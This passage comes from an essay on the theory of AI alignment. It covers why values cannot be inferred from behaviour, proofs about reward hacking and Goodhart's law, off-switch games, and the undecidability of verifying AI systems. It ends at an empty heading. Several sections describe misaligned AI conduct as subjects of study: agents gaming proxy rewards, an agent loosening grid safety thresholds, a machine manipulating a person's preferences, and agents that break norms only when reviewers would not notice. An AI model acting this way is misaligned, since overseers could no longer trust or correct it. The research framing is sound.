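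A better objection is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may itself contain something like wants and plans, since her brain produces the behaviour in roughly that way. Her real preferences would then be somewhere inside the program, even if they are labelled as part of the "planner" in the degenerate account. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar possibility with a game of poker. Alice holds a full house and calls, and she will win unless Bob has the last two tens. She may want the money and think from the cards that he probably doesn't have them. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he does. She calls in both cases, although she wants to win the hand in the first and lose it in the second.

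Alice's call doesn't reveal which she wants, but the steps in her head would. The theorem therefore covers evidence from behaviour and leaves open what an observer could learn by examining her brain. The observer would still have to know which brain state represents Bob's cards, which is the grounding problem applied to a person instead of a machine.

### How wrong a model of people can be

In practice, researchers assume a behavioural model, a rule for how people's rewards lead to their actions. The most common models assume that people act optimally, or that they are more likely to choose an action the better it is. Both are inaccurate to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out how inaccurate a model can be before the inferred reward function becomes very inaccurate too.

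Suppose a person with reward function R* acts according to the rule g, but the machine assumes the rule f. With enough data, the machine learns a reward function R for which f(R) = g(R*). The assumed rule is robust to this mistake if R is always close to R*.

Skalse and Abate needed a way to measure how close two reward functions are. Suppose one person values cake at 0.01 and salad at −0.01, and another has the reverse values. Their numbers hardly differ, but they want opposite lunches. A third person who values cake at 1 and salad at −1 wants the same lunch as the first, though their numbers are far apart. Skalse and Abate therefore used a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They then derived the exact conditions under which the inferred reward function stays close to the true one despite a given mistake in the model of behaviour,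 and concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in that reward function.

The lunch counter shows how this can happen. Suppose a machine assumes that the woman's choices follow the formula reward models use to turn a difference in reward into a probability. It sees her take cake 52.5% of the time and infers that cake is worth 0.1 more to her than salad. But the cake is next to the till, and without that nudge she would take it only 47.5% of the time, so salad is really worth 0.1 more. A shift of five percentage points has reversed the inferred preference, and watching more lunches would only confirm the error. She would hardly mind at one meal, since she is almost indifferent, but the error could add up if a machine planned all her meals.

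An inferred reward function can fit a person's behaviour well and still be wrong. Rawat and Rust give a trivial recipe that sets each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The result always fits perfectly but generally doesn't match the true rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly notes that a standard behavioural model can find a reward function for any policy that gives every action a nonzero chance, even if the model is wrong about the person.

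In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate expect that no behavioural model will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. But models can improve. Most assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, when in fact people give extra weight to immediate rewards. Someone may plan to eat salad tomorrow, for example, but choose cake today. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models reduced them. The size of the error is therefore partly contingent, even though exact inference may be out of reach.

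### What comparisons leave out

Preference training also depends on a behavioural model, which assumes that when raters compare two answers, their votes reflect only the difference in reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examines what happens if raters also have limited attention. A 50–50 split may then mean either that the two answers are equally good or that one is much better in a way raters rarely notice.

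In Xing's model, each pair of answers has a reward gap, a level of attention, and a default, which is the raters' tendency to choose one answer for reasons such as its format or position. They combine as

log-odds of the vote = default + attention × reward gap,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the share of votes for one answer divided by the share for the other. The proof that the parts can't be separated consists of rearranging this:

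default = log-odds − attention × reward gap.

Whatever rewards and levels of attention someone proposes, this formula gives defaults that make them fit the votes exactly. Suppose an agent has deleted the hospital's letter, and raters compare a cheerful report that leaves this out with a candid one that mentions it. If 60% prefer the cheerful report, the log-odds are about 0.41, and all of these explanations fit:

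| Explanation | Reward gap in favour of the cheerful report | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters notice everything and slightly prefer it | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| The candid report is much better, but raters hardly notice why | −2 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| Raters ignore the content and like the tone | any number | 0 | 0.41 |

A million more votes would only make the 0.41 more precise. A larger reward model wouldn't help either, because it would learn from the same votes.

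Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when every majority is right. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B by 60% to 40%, and A to C by the same margin. The difference between B and C is easier to see, so they prefer B to C by 88% to 12%. If comparisons are spread evenly, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. Standard training would then follow the Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate, and put B first.

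Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Cycles that no single set of scores could represent made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small. Xing points out that attention may not be the cause, because pooling different users and questions can also create cycles.

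The proof establishes a structural limit only for votes that a developer collects passively and without other evidence, and developers can collect more than votes. Xing suggests that response times could help separate the explanations, and that AI assistance could help raters notice more. When attention is low, the information in each vote grows with the square of attention, so doubling attention is about as informative as collecting four times as many votes.

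### People who are still learning

A person may also not yet know what she likes. Someone new to a film service tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers, and a machine that took her early choices as her considered preferences would be wrong. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied what an observer can infer from someone's choices while she is still learning what she likes.

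The first result assumes only that a person's average regret per choice falls towards zero. An observer can then predict her best option well by guessing that it is whatever she chose last time. The total loss from these guesses exceeds her own total regret by at most a constant.

But the observer can't learn the rest of her preferences. Suppose she only ever chooses thrillers. She may like only thrillers, or she may like all films equally. Any guess about her preferences must be wrong in at least one of these cases, and nothing she does will correct it. The observer would do badly if the thrillers ran out and it had to choose something else for her.

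The result changes if she sometimes chooses worse options, but chooses them less often the worse they are. Her choices then reveal how much she likes each option, and the observer's average error can fall towards zero. Her mistakes are useful only because the observer knows the rule that produces them, including how strongly she favours better options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this rule doesn't realistically describe human limitations, since a person would have to know the value of every option perfectly to follow it.

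### Assistance games

In all of these results the machine only watches the person, but in an assistance game it works with her and can learn from her as it goes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot take turns acting to achieve the human's objective, which only the human knows at the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which the person's preferences may differ from one round to the next.

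The main attraction is that an uncertain machine has a reason to let people stop it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a simple version, the off-switch game, in which the machine can act at once, do nothing, or let the person decide. Suppose an email agent is considering a mass deletion that would be worth 10 to its owner if she wanted it and −20 if she didn't. Doing nothing is worth 0. The other expected values depend on how sure the agent is and how often she makes the wrong decision:

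| Agent's confidence that she wants it | Act at once | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

An agent that is 70% confident should ask her even if she sometimes errs, but one that is 99% confident should ask only if she is reliable enough. If she errs 20% of the time, the more confident agent serves her presumed preferences better by going ahead without asking.

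The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised the main objection to the research programme of Russell's group at Berkeley. The agent defers because it expects to learn something from the person. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, even if its conclusion is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and will take advice on it, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

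One reply is that an agent that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need to defer to them. If it reaches the wrong answer, then its initial assumptions or its interpretation of the evidence were wrong, and the researchers should fix them. This seems right, but it is a large concession, because many people want an off switch to protect against mistakes in the agent's assumptions. The agent's uncertainty doesn't provide that protection if those same assumptions determine when the uncertainty ends. Spizzirri similarly objects that the agent is uncertain about which utility function a person has but always assumes that she has one.

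Interaction doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that what the robot should conclude from a human's action depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. If she says "stop", the robot has to assume that people who say so usually mean it in order to conclude that she wants it to stop. If it assumed instead that she was perfectly irrational, it would carry on.

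A machine that allows for human irrationality also has a reason to take control. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it may even expect to do better by changing what a person pursues. Suppose her life is worth 10 by her present preferences. The machine could get her to pursue something much easier. Her life would then be worth 100 if the new pursuit counted as what she really wants, and 9.5 by her present preferences. Even if the machine assigns only a 1% probability to the new pursuit being what she really wants, the expected value of changing her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4. This is more than 10, so a small error in the machine's assumptions about her is enough to make it favour manipulating her.

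### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People infer one another's wishes all the time, and they often agree. Most people who saw the woman look at the salad, sigh and take the cake would think she was tempted. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they can't have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it.

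Such assumptions can be simple and still be useful. Assuming that people rarely do the exact opposite of what they want lets a machine reject the perfectly irrational account, and assuming that people who regret a choice have usually made a mistake lets it reject the perfectly rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data. They consider the usual model of random mistakes too strong an assumption and simplicity too weak, but they see many possible assumptions between the two.

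Language models may get many of these assumptions from human text. In novels, letters and advice columns, people often explain what someone wanted and why she did something else. A model that predicts such passages well has to predict how people would interpret the scene at the lunch counter. Language models also answer many moral questions much as people do, which suggests that they have learned a good deal about how people judge one another. But this evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show that a model would use the same assumptions when inferring someone's wishes from her actions.

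Writing is behaviour too, so the theorem covers it. A machine could infer that everyone who writes "I regret the cake" is delighted with it. Ruling this out requires assuming that what people write about their wants and mistakes is mostly true. But this single assumption makes a vast amount of text available as evidence for the other assumptions. Developers already rely on something like it when they train a model to interpret requests as people would.

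A machine that tries to infer values from behaviour without any assumptions about people therefore faces a structural limit, which no amount of data would remove. For AI systems in general the limit is contingent, because developers can supply assumptions, and training on human text may supply many more. These assumptions will contain errors, since people misread one another, particularly across cultures, and often can't see their own biases. Skalse and Abate's results suggest that small errors of this kind can have large effects. A human assistant has the same difficulty, though, and can usually reduce it by asking.

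A model's knowledge of people must also affect how its training uses their feedback. If the reward model treats every vote as a direct measure of value, the cheerful report will still get the higher reward, even if the language model could explain what the raters missed.

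## Proofs about optimising an incomplete specification

A reward model that slightly overrates cheerful reports does no harm while it only scores them. But when a developer trains an agent to maximise the score, the agent tends towards whatever the model overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes the law's usual wording, which comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

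Suppose that an answer's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are unrelated and vary about equally. If someone picks answers at random, the errors average out. The highest-scoring answer out of a thousand will probably be better than most of the others, but on average about half of its lead over the average score will come from an error that raised its score. Optimising an imperfect proxy therefore isn't always harmful. Whether it is depends on how the errors are distributed and on what the agent gives up to raise its score.

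### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a strict standard for a safe proxy. They call a proxy "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′),

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. With an unhackable proxy, a higher proxy reward never means a lower true reward.

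Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms, but it can reverse a preference between policies if the robot sometimes acts at random. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on this proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the bedroom half the time, scores 0.5 but is worth 1.5.

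Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward function does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. Each reward function is like an arrow that points towards better policies. Unless the two arrows point in exactly the same direction, an agent that can adjust its probabilities freely can take a small step that goes forwards along one and backwards along the other. The result also holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, because both sets still allow small steps in every direction.

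With a finite list of policies, there is always a safe proxy that differs from the true reward function and still distinguishes some policies from others. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result by requiring that the policies differ from one another in more than one respect. The proof changes the true reward function gradually until two policies tie. On a long list, the first tie may come after a tiny change, so the safe proxy may be almost identical to the true reward function. The 2026 paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that have the right reward function but predict the consequences of their actions imperfectly. For these agents, even a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety, although planning over a short enough period limits the loss.

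These theorems prove that a harmful step exists, which rules out a guarantee that no gap will appear. They don't show that training will take that step or that the harm would be large. For example, a dishwashing reward is hackable if a possible policy leaves the dishes dirty but solves climate change, yet an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover that policy. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

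### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about actual losses, which a small example can illustrate. An email agent has ten hours of computing time, and spends x hours clearing messages and y hours checking what it is about to delete. The true value to its owner is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The proxy that the agent optimises includes only x.

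| Hours clearing (x) | Hours checking (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the agent starts with one hour of clearing, raising the proxy also makes the owner better off until the hours are evenly split. After that, every further increase in the proxy makes the owner worse off, and the true value falls without limit as checking approaches zero.

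Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the same thing must happen whenever all of these conditions hold:

- The proxy permanently ignores at least one thing that the person values.
- Resources are limited, so the agent can do better on the proxy by taking from what it ignores.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of possible states that are at least that good is closed and bounded.)
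- Something the proxy ignores can fall low enough to do serious damage.
- The agent optimises the proxy as far as it can.
- Nobody changes the proxy or stops the agent.

This combination makes the gap unavoidable. The limit is structural because it holds for any method of optimisation, and a more capable agent would only reach the bad outcome sooner. But the limit disappears if some of the conditions fail. If the true value were x + y, the third condition would fail, and the agent could swap each hour of checking for an hour of clearing without loss. If the agent had to spend at least an hour checking, the fourth condition would fail, and a full ten hours of work could never be worth less than 2.20.

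The third condition holds, roughly, if everything the person values has diminishing returns, which seems common. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the proxy can include only two of these, optimising it eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start, whichever two it includes.

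The theorem is about things the proxy ignores, and a proxy that only weights them wrongly may do much better. Suppose the email agent maximised 2 ln x + ln y. It would settle on about 6.7 hours of clearing and 3.3 of checking, which is worth 3.10, and further optimisation would not change that split. This is some reason to prefer a reward model that gives at least some weight to everything people notice over a simple measure such as an empty inbox.

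However, a small error in the wrong place can do a lot of harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that is correct everywhere except in one state, which is useful only as a means to a goal. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 100, but the agent must then spend about a thousand steps in an ordinary state before it can try again, so pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 5 for every step spent in the means state, the agent maximises the proxy by staying there forever. A developer who tested the proxy on ordinary behaviour might find a very low average error, because agents would rarely have stayed in that state.

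### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information a designer would need to put into an objective to make it safe, if the objective rates outcomes and is fixed in advance. One of its examples is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. The designer can forbid this once someone thinks of it, but there may be too many such possibilities to list.

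Their theorem gives a minimum:

bits of information about people's values ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest chance that any one outcome will be attainable, and D is larger when an arbitrary objective would lead to worse results. For instance, if the safety threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective would give about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is then one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 4 billion bits.

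That is only half a gigabyte, and developers already train language models on far more text. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes in case most prove unattainable.

The requirement is so large partly because the theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others. An agent that learned it is bad to delete a hospital's letter would learn nothing about deleting a bank's. Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They argue that the requirement would still be very large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But people's values are also related across groups, and an agent that learned those relations would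 need less information. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a safe objective is unattainable for a model that has learned a great deal about people from their writing.

### Optimising less

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent can benefit from even a very poor specification if it optimises only moderately. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". In the email example, the agent should stop at five hours of clearing. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy keeps rising.

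Preference training limits optimisation with the KL penalty on drift from the old policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the old policy occasionally produces a worthless output with an erroneous score of t, and the new policy produces it with probability 10/t. This raises the average reward by 10. How large the penalty is depends on how rare the output was before:

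| Erroneous score (t) | New frequency | Penalty if the old frequency was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Penalty if it was e^−t (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the agent can earn a large extra reward for almost no penalty. It behaves like the old policy nearly all the time, so its owner gains nothing. With a light tail, a large extra reward still brings a large penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the penalty makes true value grow without limit.

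They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences that one of the models overrated. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.026, with a penalty of more than 13. Developers can also rule out this kind of failure by capping the reward, although a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to care about very large losses or gains.

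The assumption that errors are unrelated to true value is harder to defend. If a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre answers, those answers will get the highest scores, and strong optimisation will favour them over excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why true quality has fallen under strong optimisation in experiments, even though the errors seem light-tailed.

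In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use self-driving cars to illustrate how designers choose proxies. A designer who wants the cars to improve traffic might reward average speed, because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. But cars trained on this reward blocked the slip roads, which kept the motorway fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely. They say a proxy has been hacked when optimising it gives a worse true result than a trusted base policy, such as ordinary driving. They consider Skalse's definition too strict to be realistic.

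If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The gains are in standard deviations, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent has moved from the situations and actions usual under the base policy. For example, with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and χ² = 0.36, the true gain is at least 0.175. If χ² rises to 1 with the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.125, so the agent may have made matters worse.

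The bound depends on situations as well as actions, which matters in long tasks. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time changed the agent's actions only slightly but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The base policy's true score was −73, and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. The best chi-squared penalty on actions alone gave −75, while a penalty on both situations and actions gave −48, close to the −43 from training on the true reward.

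These penalties weaken the fifth of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, complete optimisation, but the bound applies only if the agent never does anything that the base policy would never do. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that is meant to discover new methods. It also doesn't ensure that any improvement is possible, and a designer can't calculate r without some measurements of the true reward.

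### Correcting the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can inspect the results at regular intervals and then change the proxy or switch the agent off. If the agent may waste resources, inspections guarantee nothing, because the agent could do enormous damage for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first one. If the agent wastes nothing, true value must rise at first, provided that the proxy always includes whatever currently matters most per unit of resources and the agent changes the world slowly enough between inspections.

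In the email example, an extra hour of clearing is initially worth about nine times as much as an hour of checking. An owner who looked at the results each time the agent moved an hour from checking to clearing could change the proxy when the split was nearly even. If the agent moved 8.98 hours before she looked, the true value would already be −1.61. The proof therefore includes an explicit condition about speed, which was Wiener's worry.

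The person can also forbid the agent from affecting anything the proxy ignores. This is safe, but an agent that started with one hour of clearing and nine of checking could do nothing, because all ten hours are already in use. When people value many things, combining the two methods works better. At each inspection, the person tells the agent to trade the most valuable use of resources against the least valuable and to leave everything else alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, this eventually leads to the best possible outcome, even though the proxy is incomplete at every step.

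So an incomplete specification does not lead to a permanent gap if people can keep correcting it. But the proof assumes that they can see everything they care about and know how much each thing matters. A rater who never looks in the bin would not know when to change the proxy. The agent must also leave people able to change it.

### How people fill the gaps in contracts

People have always worked with incomplete specifications. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Nobody can foresee every such case, and writing down even the foreseeable ones would cost too much. Sometimes people deliberately leave a question open until they know more.

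These contracts work because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job if she broke it, and she would probably feel bad. A robot rewarded for moving boxes and not penalised for breaking things would have no such reason to avoid the vase.

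Adding a list of norms to the robot's reward function would not solve this, because the list would be incomplete too. If the boxes contained equipment for injured patients, most people would accept a broken vase, unless perhaps the vase was sacred to those patients. The paper therefore proposes that machines learn to work out what a community would expect in each case. This looked like a distant goal in 2018, but a language model can now answer most questions of this kind, including the one about the vase. The limit on machines' knowledge of the missing terms therefore seems to be contingent.

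The box carrier also has a reason to act on what she knows. A developer can try to give an agent such a reason by having people or another model judge whether it respected the unwritten terms. But those judgements then become part of the proxy, and the agent will optimise them too.

Economists have studied a similar problem in jobs where some tasks are easier to measure than others. If teachers' pay depends on test results, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Likewise, if the developer of an AI agent can't measure how carefully the agent checks, a weaker reward for clearing the inbox might produce a better result than a strong one.

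### Violations that nobody notices

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that reward can teach a norm only as a penalty for breaking it, and that training applies this penalty only when it detects a violation. They compare trained agents to drivers who slow down for a speed camera and then speed up again.

Their example is an email agent that negotiates for its owner and must not disclose private messages. Suppose that closing a deal earns 10, that forwarding a private message would close it, and that reviewers catch 30% of violations and deduct 20 for each. The expected penalty is 6, so the agent gains 4 on average by forwarding the message. Doubling the deduction would raise the expected penalty to 12 and remove the incentive. But if the agent could tell which sessions the reviewers would check, it could forward messages only in the others, and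 no deduction, however large, would deter it.

Training can't favour an agent that always keeps confidences over one that keeps them only when reviewers would notice a breach. The two agents behave identically when reviewers would notice. When reviewers would miss a breach in a session that counts towards the reward, the second agent sometimes closes deals that the first can't, and so earns more. This advantage grows with the reward for finishing tasks.

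Baum and colleagues argue that the reward favours this behaviour, but they don't claim that every trained model will adopt it. They accept that a bias towards simple rules would favour the agent that always complies, since it doesn't have to track who is watching. Hidden tests could also help, because an agent that can't distinguish a test from ordinary use can't behave differently in the two. Baum and colleagues reply that no test can confirm that the agent didn't notice it was being tested, and that it becomes less safe to assume so as models improve. The argument is therefore strongest for capable agents that receive large rewards for finishing tasks and can tell when someone is checking.

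They suggest rewarding agents for stopping and handing a decision back when there is no legitimate way to finish. For norms that no gain should outweigh, they would make violations impossible. For example, the email agent would need a person's permission to message anyone outside an approved list. These restrictions can't fully prevent the agent from paraphrasing a secret in a message it is allowed to send, and someone must specify in advance which actions to block.

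Deletion is easy to block by letting the agent archive messages but giving it no permission to delete them. The hospital's letter would then survive regardless of what the agent had learned from its rewards, though the owner would still have to look in the archive to find it. The restriction guarantees a minimum of something the proxy leaves out, so the fourth of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions might no longer hold.

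## Proofs about verification, prediction and the cost of agreement

Withholding permissions, such as permission to delete, isn't enough to secure most of what people want from an agent. They would like a test that determines whether any given AI system will behave as they require. Mathematicians proved in the twentieth century that no such test exists for computer programs in general, and some recent papers conclude from this that misalignment is inevitable.

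### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten soon stops, while one that searches for an odd number divisible by two runs forever. With longer programs, it can be very hard to tell whether they will stop. Running a program may not give the answer, because one that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. The halting problem is to find a single method that determines, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

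Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method. Suppose there were a checker, H, that took the text of any program and an input and always reported correctly whether the program would stop. Someone could then use H to write another program, T, which takes the text of a program p and follows these steps:

1. Use H to find out whether p would stop if its input were its own text.
2. If H reports that p would stop, run forever.
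3. If H reports that p would run forever, stop.

When T runs on its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it will stop, and it stops if H reports that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no checker can be right about every program.

The proof finds a different troublesome program for each checker. It doesn't produce one program that defeats them all, and there isn't one. T either stops on its own text or doesn't, so one of two very crude checkers, which always report "stops" and "runs forever", is right about it. "Undecidable" therefore describes an unlimited collection of questions that no single method can answer, and it leaves open whether someone can answer any particular question in the collection. (Some particular questions may still be impossible to settle from a given set of axioms, by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem.)

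### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result to nearly everything else about what programs do. Suppose a checker, C, could tell for every program whether it ever deletes the hospital's letter. Take any program p and any input w, and write a mail program with two steps:

1. Run p on w and ignore the result.
2. Delete the hospital's letter.

The mail program reaches its second step only if p stops on w. Anyone with C could therefore solve the halting problem by checking the mail program. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so C can't exist.

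Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply it to AI. They suppose that people's wishes are already available as a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns approval or disapproval. Even then, no procedure can decide for every AI program whether the judge would approve all of its outputs. They also describe a program that would defeat any proposed verifier by running the verifier on its own code and doing the opposite of what the verifier reports. Melo and colleagues recount that Alfonseca and colleagues used the same mathematics in 2021 to argue that no procedure can decide whether an AI system will harm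 people or whether people can contain it.

These proofs concern Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited time and memory could. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a deployed language model isn't strictly Turing-complete, because it reads a limited amount of text and calculates with limited precision. One pass through such a network always stops, so a tester could in principle try every input, but in practice there are far too many.

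An agent that calls a language model repeatedly may not be guaranteed to stop, so the halting problem applies again. Melo and colleagues recommend a hard limit on the number of steps. The agent then always stops, and its behaviour becomes decidable, though deciding it could still take far too long.

### Whether undecidable means misaligned

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, including senior author Hector Zenil, draw a much stronger conclusion in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). They claim "a mathematical proof of the inevitability of misalignment", arguing that any AI system general enough to match or surpass people will show undecidable behaviour that nobody can predict by a shortcut, so no controlling system can force it to be aligned. The preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI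 Alignment Problem* (2025), is more direct and calls full alignment a mathematical impossibility for Turing-complete systems.

*Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), from Zenil's university, King's College London, more cautiously reports that "perfect guaranteed alignment" is impossible. That follows from the theorems if the guarantee has to come from one method that works for every system. But a short program shows that the theorems don't imply that every sufficiently general system is misaligned.

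Melo and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. The number should lie between 0 and 1, but the network might produce anything. A developer can pass the network's number x through this program:

- If x is less than 0, return 0.
- If x is more than 1, return 1.
- Otherwise, return x.

Every number falls under one of the three lines, and each line returns a number between 0 and 1. This proves that the program meets its specification for every number the network could produce, although nobody has tested more than a few. Rice's theorem implies that no method can decide for all programs whether they always return a number between 0 and 1, but we can easily prove that this one does.

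The same device works for a Turing-complete agent. Suppose the owner's mail system replaces every "delete" command with "archive" before carrying it out. The agent can perform any computation, and there may be no way to predict its next command, but her messages survive. An agent can be unpredictable without behaving badly. Predicting a strong chess program's next move requires much the same calculations as the program performs, but a few lines of code ensure that the move is legal.

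Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose living with misalignment by letting many different AI agents keep one another in check. They staged ten ethical debates totalling 1,029 comments. In some, a person tried to provoke commercial models, and in others two open models tried to provoke other open models. The open models changed their opinions far more often, and the researchers regard this variety as protection against any single system dominating. Their proposal may be a good idea, but the proof gives little reason to prefer it. Several programs running together are also a program, so if undecidability ruled out relying on one agent, it would also rule out relying on a balance between many.

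Someone has to write the judge that a filter uses to approve or reject each output, and it is much easier to write one that checks whether an output deletes something than one that checks whether the user would want it. Großmann also cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs is intractable in some settings. A filter can guarantee only properties that a program can recognise in the output in a reasonable time, so whether a filter is enough depends on the property it has to guarantee.

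### Judging programs by how they work

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Alfonseca and colleagues misapplied Rice's theorem, which is about what a program computes. Fox uses "trait" for any feature that separates some machines from others, including speed or memory use. A trait such as "has exactly 100 internal states" is easy to check, although some machines have it and others don't.

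Fox suggests that intelligence is partly a matter of speed, since a chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly seem intelligent. Adding useless steps to a program slows it down without changing its answers, so two programs with identical answers can differ in whether they meet a time limit. Rice's theorem alone therefore can't show that a trait with such a limit is undecidable.

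A time limit can turn a question that no checker can answer for every program into one that a checker can. No checker can decide for every mail program whether it ever deletes a letter. But if the requirement is that the program always finishes within a thousand steps and never deletes a letter, a checker can decide whether any program meets it. In a thousand steps a program can read at most a thousand symbols, so there are only finitely many cases to try.

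However, Fox also proves that some traits outside the scope of Rice's theorem are undecidable. Any requirement that concerns only outputs remains undecidable too, and many people would define safety that way. Fox's result helps developers who are free to demand more than good outputs, because they can insist on a design that makes the outputs possible to check. Melo and colleagues also recommend this when they propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties.

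### Checkers that are sound, complete and fast

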